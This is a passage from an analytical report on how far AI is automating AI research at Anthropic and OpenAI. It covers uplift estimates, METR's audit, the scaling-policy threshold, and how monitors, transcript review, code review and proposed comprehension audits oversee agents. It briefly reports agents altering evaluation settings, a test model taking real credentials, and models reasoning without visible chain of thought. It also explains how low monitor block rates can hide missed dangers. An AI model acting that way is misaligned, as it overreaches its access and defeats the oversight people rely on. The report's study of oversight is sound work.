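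Safety's share of AI-led R&D computing was about 12 percent, twice its share of all R&D computing. If both figures are right, at most half of R&D computing was AI-led, because otherwise AI-led safety research would have used more computing power than all safety research combined. The figures also mean that an hour of chip time spent on safety was about twice as likely to be AI-led as an hour spent on anything else. This may be because people still direct large training runs, which use so much computing power that they would lower the AI-led share of capabilities work. But it could also mean that Anthropic is delegating safety research faster than other research, even though safety research has a shortage of automatic scores.

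One week of records is too little to tell whether a rise in safety's share of computing power comes from more safety research or less of other work. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units and a training run using 40 units ends, safety's share rises to 10 percent with no additional experiments. Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety research. 박정환's summary suggests that companies publish their definitions along with the figures and let outsiders rerun the classification on a random sample.

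OpenAI has also published records of how its use of computing power changed after it restricted a line of research. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59 percent. Computing power used for other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. People could still stop a particular piece of work, but total training and experimentation hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by a restriction will naturally go to other uses.

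### Who chose the work

A rating of AL4 doesn't show who came up with the request that the AI carried out. One researcher may have thought about a question for a month before asking an agent to investigate it, while another may have approved the "suggested next steps" at the end of the agent's last report. The index gives both tasks the same rating, though the second researcher has handed over much of the decision about what to investigate.

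OpenAI has come closest to measuring who does the work. It sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers deciding what to work on, design, coding, running and analysing experiments, and communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens the agents wrote. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

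That may well be true, but the token count is poor evidence for it, because decisions are short. A recommendation to drop one architecture and scale up another fits in a paragraph, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every strategic decision, planning would be a tiny part of what they wrote. A better measure would start from the decisions themselves, such as the hundred largest allocations of computing power in a quarter. For each one, the company could record who first proposed it, which alternatives the person in charge saw, and whether that person changed anything. If researchers almost never reject or change what agents propose, either the proposals are excellent or the researchers have stopped judging them. A colleague who independently reviewed a few dozen cases could probably tell which.

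Some staff comments published by Anthropic suggest that some employees are already losing track of their own work. One said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so they can't show how common this is. But an employee who has lost track would have trouble judging an agent's proposal for what to do next, and such proposals are likely to become more frequent. OpenAI wants to move beyond its research intern to an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions.

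## How much AI speeds up AI development: trials, surveys and an outside audit

A company can hand a great deal of work to AI without getting much faster. Uplift is how many times more a researcher or organisation achieves with AI than without it. Calculating it requires knowing what the same people would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have tried to estimate it by withholding AI at random, surveying people, working backwards from the amount of code, and studying a company from the inside. Their estimates run from slightly below one to about twelve, partly because they measure different things: how much faster people finish tasks, how much more research they get done, or how much faster the company's models improve.

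### Taking the AI away

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 real tasks on software they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

The slowdown is out of date, since the models of the time were no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, attributes the overestimate partly to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to people at an AI company today.

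METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither reduction was clearly different from zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers would not work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

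Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. A trial of all ten tasks would show a saving of 25 percent. If the developer holds back the five that AI speeds up, the trial would show no saving. A trial with tasks held back in this way will underestimate the uplift, and the underestimate will grow as AI becomes more useful.

The refusals also matter for human control, because a researcher can reject an agent's work only if somebody is willing to do it another way. By early 2026, many programmers would not write code without AI even when METR paid them.

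### Asking people

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. METR's own survey in May covered a wider range of engineers and researchers, who reported a roughly twofold uplift. In October, the average answer in informal emoji polls of Anthropic's staff on Slack was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

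Taken literally, even a fourfold increase in productivity is enormous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that it could mean Anthropic would be just as well off losing its AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers it very unlikely that AI helps this much.

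People may misjudge their speed, as they did in the 2025 trial. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their estimated fourfold uplift would actually be about 2.7-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools.

Researchers who estimate their own speedup may also count work they would never have done by hand. For example, a researcher might spend four hours of an eight-hour day on core work, at twice the old speed, and the other four on dashboards and side projects, at ten times the old speed. All of this would have taken 8 + 40 = 48 hours by hand, so the researcher can honestly report a sixfold speedup. But if the 40 hours of dashboards and side projects were worth only a tenth as much per hour as core work, the day's output is worth 8 + 4 = 12 hours of core work. Dividing by the eight hours worked gives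 an uplift of 1.5.

A survey's design can also introduce errors. METR reviewed a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Working backwards from the code

In a note that METR published in July 2026, Kwa tried to infer researchers' uplift from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge. The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

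research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

If people write M times as much code and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Extra code may be of little use if researchers have no more time to think about results, so Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes badly, researchers move their time away from coding, and they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster. The time this frees for other work brings the uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes very well, researchers spend nearly all of their time on it, AI needs to make coding only about four times faster, and the uplift is 3.07. The result hardly depends on this assumption, which nobody can check,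 but that is a coincidence of assuming a roughly eightfold increase in code.

The estimate depends much more on β. The same formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable.

Code may also be worth less than before. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same task. In the 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with it (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). If the same were true at Anthropic, correcting for it would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person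 jumped from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next, and AI was already writing most of the code when that jump began.

Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree.

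In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both estimates can be right, because research also needs computing power, which AI does not increase. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by Kwa, suggests that research speeds up by roughly the researchers' uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would then make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5.

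### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Inferences of this kind use a single published number, but METR had access to much more. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself.

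The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's score on this index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other analyses, such as those assuming a different spread of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

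The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The broader figure is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace. No comparable outside audit appears to exist for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

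Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on that jump, suggested that it might be temporary if Mythos was just a larger model than its predecessors, or that Anthropic might have tuned its models to its own benchmarks. METR also had access to newer, unreleased models, and their scores make a lasting change more likely. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration.

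Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. News reports often left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said only that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction matters because AI is strongest on such tasks, and its research judgement could be improving much more slowly than the index.

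### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

AI might be having this effect by making experiments faster to implement. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI, so the 80 percent figure is METR's subjective judgement, not a measurement.

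Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI, working without people, might soon make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, which it could not yet do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a shortage of computing power or slow experiments soon stopping the feedback, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out.

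The redactions also cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That is plausible, but the same reason would apply to almost any evidence that would settle the question.

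METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed the pressures it was under. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split. The check would have tested one of the measures Anthropic had chosen because they were easy to verify.

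METR's conclusion is still more credible than Anthropic's own statements. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Sceptical people raised their estimates in response to the evidence, so the acceleration is likely real, although its size remains very uncertain.

### Whether researchers could be ten times faster

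The available estimates describe several different quantities:

| What the estimate describes | Whose work, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a task, measured in a trial | Open-source developers, early 2025 | 0.84× |
| Own uplift, self-reported | Engineers and researchers, May 2026 | about 2× |
| Own output, self-reported | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | about 4× |
| Speed at own work, informal polls | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | about 12× |
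| A researcher's output, inferred from code | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5× to 2.8× |
| Pace at which models improve on the capabilities index | Anthropic, since October 2025 | 1.9× |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the modest figure in the last row implies a very large uplift for researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

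Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. If the growth in computing power has not accelerated, software must now contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before, for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that AI has sped up software progress by roughly two to three times.

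Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI multiplies only the researchers' work, it has to multiply that work by four to nine, the square of the software speedup.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, researchers need an uplift of about ten. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in their October polls, but those polls are too imprecise to confirm the guess.

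Her estimate is hard to reconcile with the one based on code. In Kwa's simplest formula, coding agents alone could produce a tenfold uplift only if people wrote a hundred times as much code as before, since 100^0.5 = 10. In the spring they wrote eight times as much. AI may be helping with far more than code, or the uplift may have grown very quickly since then. The index may also overstate how much progress has accelerated, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. It is hard to tell which of these explanations is right without the redacted evidence.

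### The dispute over "dramatic acceleration"

These measurements have consequences because Anthropic has written a speedup threshold into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of meeting the threshold for automated R&D. A single model could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which nobody suggests has happened. Or AI could dramatically accelerate progress, which requires the following:

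- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate.
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

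The policy's threshold depends on how fast models improve, not on how productive researchers are, so a fourfold or even twelvefold productivity gain reported in a staff poll does not meet it.

The conclusion could depend on the choice of baseline. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace over the preceding nineteen months, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch was, for example, 15 percent faster than the average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to 1.65. METR also warns that a slow period before late 2025 may make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

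The argument about Anthropic's evidence started before anyone thought the threshold was close. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D at very low. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up R&D substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

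By August, acceleration had become the main issue. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The public version of the risk report put the speedup below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

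METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's risk report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and thought the public version had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

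Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, in documents for its public share sale. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

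These statements are compatible because Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but they still disagree about whether the doubling has already happened. The published data cannot settle that, because METR's interval runs from well below two to well above it. It would also be strange for a company to take very different precautions at 1.97 and 2.03, since a measurement this imprecise cannot distinguish them.

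Deciding on the basis of forecasts makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so waiting for them means acting late. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. METR could at least examine the data behind the figure of 1.97, whereas Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, while investors may find rapid acceleration attractive.

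### Speed and control

Neither a doubled pace of development nor a rating of AL4 shows who is making the decisions. Researchers who can now try ideas that used to be too much trouble may even have gained control, because testing a hunch takes less effort than arguing about it.

The speedup gives a rough idea of how much progress Anthropic would lose by refusing AI's help. If the company works at twice its old pace and would work at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, switching off the agents would slow its progress by 40 percent. Research that now takes six months would take ten. The real loss could be larger, because staff are out of practice at working without AI and, if Cotra is right, the easier ideas have already been used up. Losing the researchers would probably still slow Anthropic more. If AI depends on them for the most important parts of training, removing them would reduce progress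 by much more than 40 percent, and Anthropic would not yet have reached what Cotra calls parity.

Acceleration also makes it harder to notice changes in time. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. It also told investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company may lose sight of some processes, to the point where no person or group can easily understand and control them.

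Outside reviewers are further behind. METR published its judgement on the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

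## How well people still oversee the work

Oversight means people or other AI systems checking AI work, with the power to stop or correct it. Faster research gives people more to check and less time to check it. Oversight should be easier to observe than most other parts of control, because checks leave traces such as blocked actions, rejected changes and review comments on code. But a lack of traces can mean either that little went wrong or that nobody checked.

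### Needed, possible and actual oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the framework Chan and colleagues published in March 2026, separates three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much people could provide, given their expertise, time and tools. Oversight achieved is how much they actually provide. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved, so it can widen while capacity stays the same.

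Suppose a team can properly review 100 changes a week. In spring its agents make 80 changes a week that need review, and the team reviews them all. By autumn the agents make 400, and the team, busy with other things, reviews 60. The number of unreviewed changes has grown from zero to 340 a week, and it would be 300 even if the team reviewed the 100 it still can. The company could truthfully report that it has as many reviewers as before and that they are just as skilled.

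Demand for oversight can also grow without more changes to oversee. If each new model is a bigger jump in ability, a mistaken decision to train one does more harm. Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents log much more of their work than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, while its staff would not tolerate being watched that way. Researchers who no longer write routine code could use the time to check work, though Chan and colleagues note that they might use it to make models more capable instead.

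The framework proposes 14 metrics in four groups. These are the ones most relevant to oversight:

| Type | Metric | What it measures | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | How often the company's checks catch an agent that testers have told to sabotage research | Capacity | Agents may behave differently without such instructions |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Demand and oversight achieved | Researchers may understate AI's part |
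| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Oversight achieved | Hours do not measure attention |
| Operational | Defects in AI output, by how closely people reviewed it | The gap | People may not find the defects |
| Operational | Agents' attempts to subvert research | Demand | Agents may hide them |
| Organisational | Actions that agents may take without approval | Demand | A required approval may still be careless |

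The comparison of defects is the most informative because it measures the gap directly, but Chan and colleagues also expect it to take companies the most effort. No company appears to have published such a comparison. A count of subversion attempts could include a July 2026 incident in which agents changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's research computers, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

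### A billion decisions and fifty transcripts

In September, Anthropic published figures on how well it oversees its agents. One monitoring system checks an agent's action before it happens and can block or change it, and another examines what agents have already done. According to IT之家, agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and the first system blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month.

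The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts, the records of what agents did, for further checks each week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Anthropic also says it flags one or two in every thousand pieces of agent activity. If each piece is a transcript, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people review one in every one to two million.

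A lack of staff can't fully explain a figure as low as 50. At two hours each, 50 transcripts take 100 hours a week, which is work for two or three people. Reading all 100,000, even at half an hour each, would take 1,250 people working full time. Anthropic could choose a number well between the two, so its staff probably oversee far less of this work than they could.

That may be reasonable if the automated ranking puts the worst cases at the top. But if 1 percent of the other flagged transcripts contain a serious problem, about 1,000 problems a week never reach a person. If reviewers also read 50 of those transcripts at random each week, they would have a 39 percent chance of finding a problem in the first week and a 98 percent chance within eight weeks. This small sample would be a good test of the ranking, and it would roughly double a very small workload.

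OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable figures.

### What a low block rate can mean

A low block rate is good news only if the monitor catches most of the dangerous actions. About 20,000 blocks in a billion decisions could come from very different situations:

| Dangerous actions | Share that the monitor catches | Harmless actions it blocks by mistake | Total blocks |
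|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | all | none | 20,000 |
| 200,000 | 10% | none | 20,000 |
| none | – | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |

In the second case, 180,000 dangerous actions get through. The framework's experimental metric could help tell the cases apart. If testers plant 100 dangerous actions and the monitor catches 95, the second case becomes very unlikely. The block rate also depends on what counts as a decision. If agents start opening ten times as many files, the rate falls even though they are doing just as much harm.

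A monitor may also report nothing because it is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier that should have blocked dangerous biological requests never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), this system handled 133 million conversations involving about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off the blocking and, by accident, the logging. The records would have contained no blocks for eleven months, as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

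Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff read 62 that it had marked as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This classifier monitored people rather than agents, but a monitor for agents can fail in the same way.

Reviews of past transcripts can also miss incidents. Goryachev (2026) reports in a blog post that Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed an incident in which a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 took login credentials from real outside systems. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many, found it. It was the fourth such incident, and in all four the testers had told the model that it had no internet access when it did.

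### Code review as a bottleneck

People at Anthropic can no longer easily read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to show what they are doing.

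The problem is easiest to see in code review, where another engineer reads each change before it joins the shared code. Anthropic's engineers each produce eight times as much code as in 2024, so someone there who used to review code for five hours a week would now need forty at the old reading speed. Review therefore limits how much faster the whole process can get, an example of Amdahl's law.

An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

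People had missed those bugs, so AI review can clearly add to human review, but that doesn't mean it can replace it. Suppose engineers introduce 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80. AI review might catch seven of the other 20, for a total of 87. If the company then drops human review, the total depends on how many of the first 80 the AI would catch. Anthropic's test could not measure that because it covered only bugs that people had missed. If the AI would catch 60 of the 80, the total falls to 67.

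The test also covered only bugs that caused noticeable incidents. Users complain when a chat service breaks, but a faulty reward signal can shape a model for weeks without any visible failure.

Some OpenAI researchers now read little code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These two accounts don't show how common this is at OpenAI.

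People can stop approving each step without giving up oversight. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes Anthropic's data on users of its agents. New users tend to approve each action in advance and interrupt the agent in about 5 percent of turns. Experienced users more often let the agent act without approval, but they interrupt in about 9 percent of turns. The rates aren't directly comparable, because new users can refuse an action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt.

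The experienced users' approach works well when mistakes are visible as they happen, as when an agent starts editing the wrong file. It would not have helped the researcher with the lenient grader, because her reward chart kept climbing. Anthropic is nevertheless moving toward this approach. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and put the company at step 3, where people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

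People's capacity to oversee the work may eventually shrink too. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior roles make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring and that hiring managers increasingly value judgement and autonomy over technical expertise. But engineers usually learn to judge code by writing it. In experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned without it. On average, they were not significantly faster.

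### Human review in open-source AI projects

AI companies' review records are mostly private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who commented on what. Their data cover 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Between those periods, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent.

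People other than the author still review most of these changes. The share reviewed stayed at about 80 percent for changes with no detectable AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but that difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor.

Human review comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their 2024 level on changes without detectable AI use and to 36 percent on changes with it. Code per contributor grew to 2.8 times its earlier level, so even at the 46 percent rate, a contributor gets very roughly 1.3 times as many comments in total as before (2.8 × 0.46). Reviewers may be working as hard as ever while a growing share of the code gets little attention.

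Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less care, though. AI often writes more lines for the same task, and automated reviewers may catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. Detection of AI-written code is also incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 percent of changes by the end of the period and treat this as a minimum, so the group "without AI" contains some AI-written code.

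Bodkin and colleagues' most worrying figures concern 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, at least 300 in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 percent by 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the later figure was 40 percent, so part of the drop occurred because the mix of projects changed. These accounts may be the best preview of a company where agents submit most of the changes. But the researchers identified them by volume alone, and some may run simple scripts whose changes need little review.

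### Making people explain the work

A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, and none of these counts would show that. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. Independent experts pick a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice and question them for up to about ninety minutes, much as in a doctoral thesis defence. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

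For each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one of the people overseeing the work has to show a thorough understanding. Good familiarity is enough for the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field knows too little about that.

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work, and the company has to pause any release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release systems and has to withdraw affected releases. This would enforce the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what a system does. The researcher with the lenient grader could not have said which fixes the grader accepted, so an audit of that change would have stopped the run.

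But the auditors would have to pick that change, and they can examine only a few. If the responsible people fail to understand a quarter of a company's work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such failure. If they fail to understand 10 percent of it, 22 audits have a 90 percent chance, but at 1 percent the chance falls to about 20 percent. So audits would be good at detecting a general loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous change, unless the auditors had other reasons to suspect it.

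Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would spend around 1,000 hours in total, or 45 hours per audit, and the company would spend about 150 hours. That is little time for a company with thousands of employees. Finding qualified auditors would be harder, because they need to know as much as the researchers they question.

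The larger drawback of the audits would be lost speed. If researchers have to understand everything they approve in order to pass, they must either read much more or let their agents do less, and the company loses part of the speed it gained from automation. Rivals without audits would keep that speed. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and they think binding rules for all companies would be the best protection.

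Researchers could also cram before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, but a capable model could probably teach a team a lot about the team's own code in a day or two. The auditors are supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work, partly from documents written at the time, but agents can write those documents too. Cramming would at least leave someone who understood the work, though by then the agents might have built a lot on top of it.

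Auditors who depend on the company for income or access also have reasons to be lenient. And a team can pass while making a bad decision, because the proposed rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. No frontier company has tried the audits, so no one knows whether auditors would agree on who had passed. The pilot would have auditors grade separately to test this, with a target of 90 percent agreement.

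### How much people can see inside a model

The audits don't require researchers to explain the model itself because interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has not advanced far enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

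The teams are still trying to look inside models. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and monitors based on such tools already run in production. A reviewer might learn from them that a model suspects it is being tested, for example, but not how it reached that suspicion. Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

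Other ways of overseeing models are becoming more necessary because the easier method, reading a model's chain of thought, is getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could therefore block fewer actions with each new model, even if the models behave no better.

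## Forecasts of when people stop being needed

How long companies have to improve their oversight depends partly on how soon AI could do the research without people. Forecasters offered many dates for this in 2026, but they were often dating different events:

- automated coding, when AI writes nearly all the code
- AI leading most research, when more than half of the work is at AL4 and people supervise it
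- full automation, when AI could carry on the research with nobody involved
- loss of control, when people can no longer change what happens.

Anthropic has largely reached the first, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of its merged code. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the last two separately, though they are easy to confuse. People might play no part in the research but still be able to shut it down, or they might keep their jobs in it past what he calls the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions make no practical difference.

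Full automation also has more than one definition. For Clark, it means that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor by itself, even if people would do it better. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company has one when it would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is close to what Cotra calls parity, so people may still be very useful to such a company.

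### Why experts could not agree in 2025

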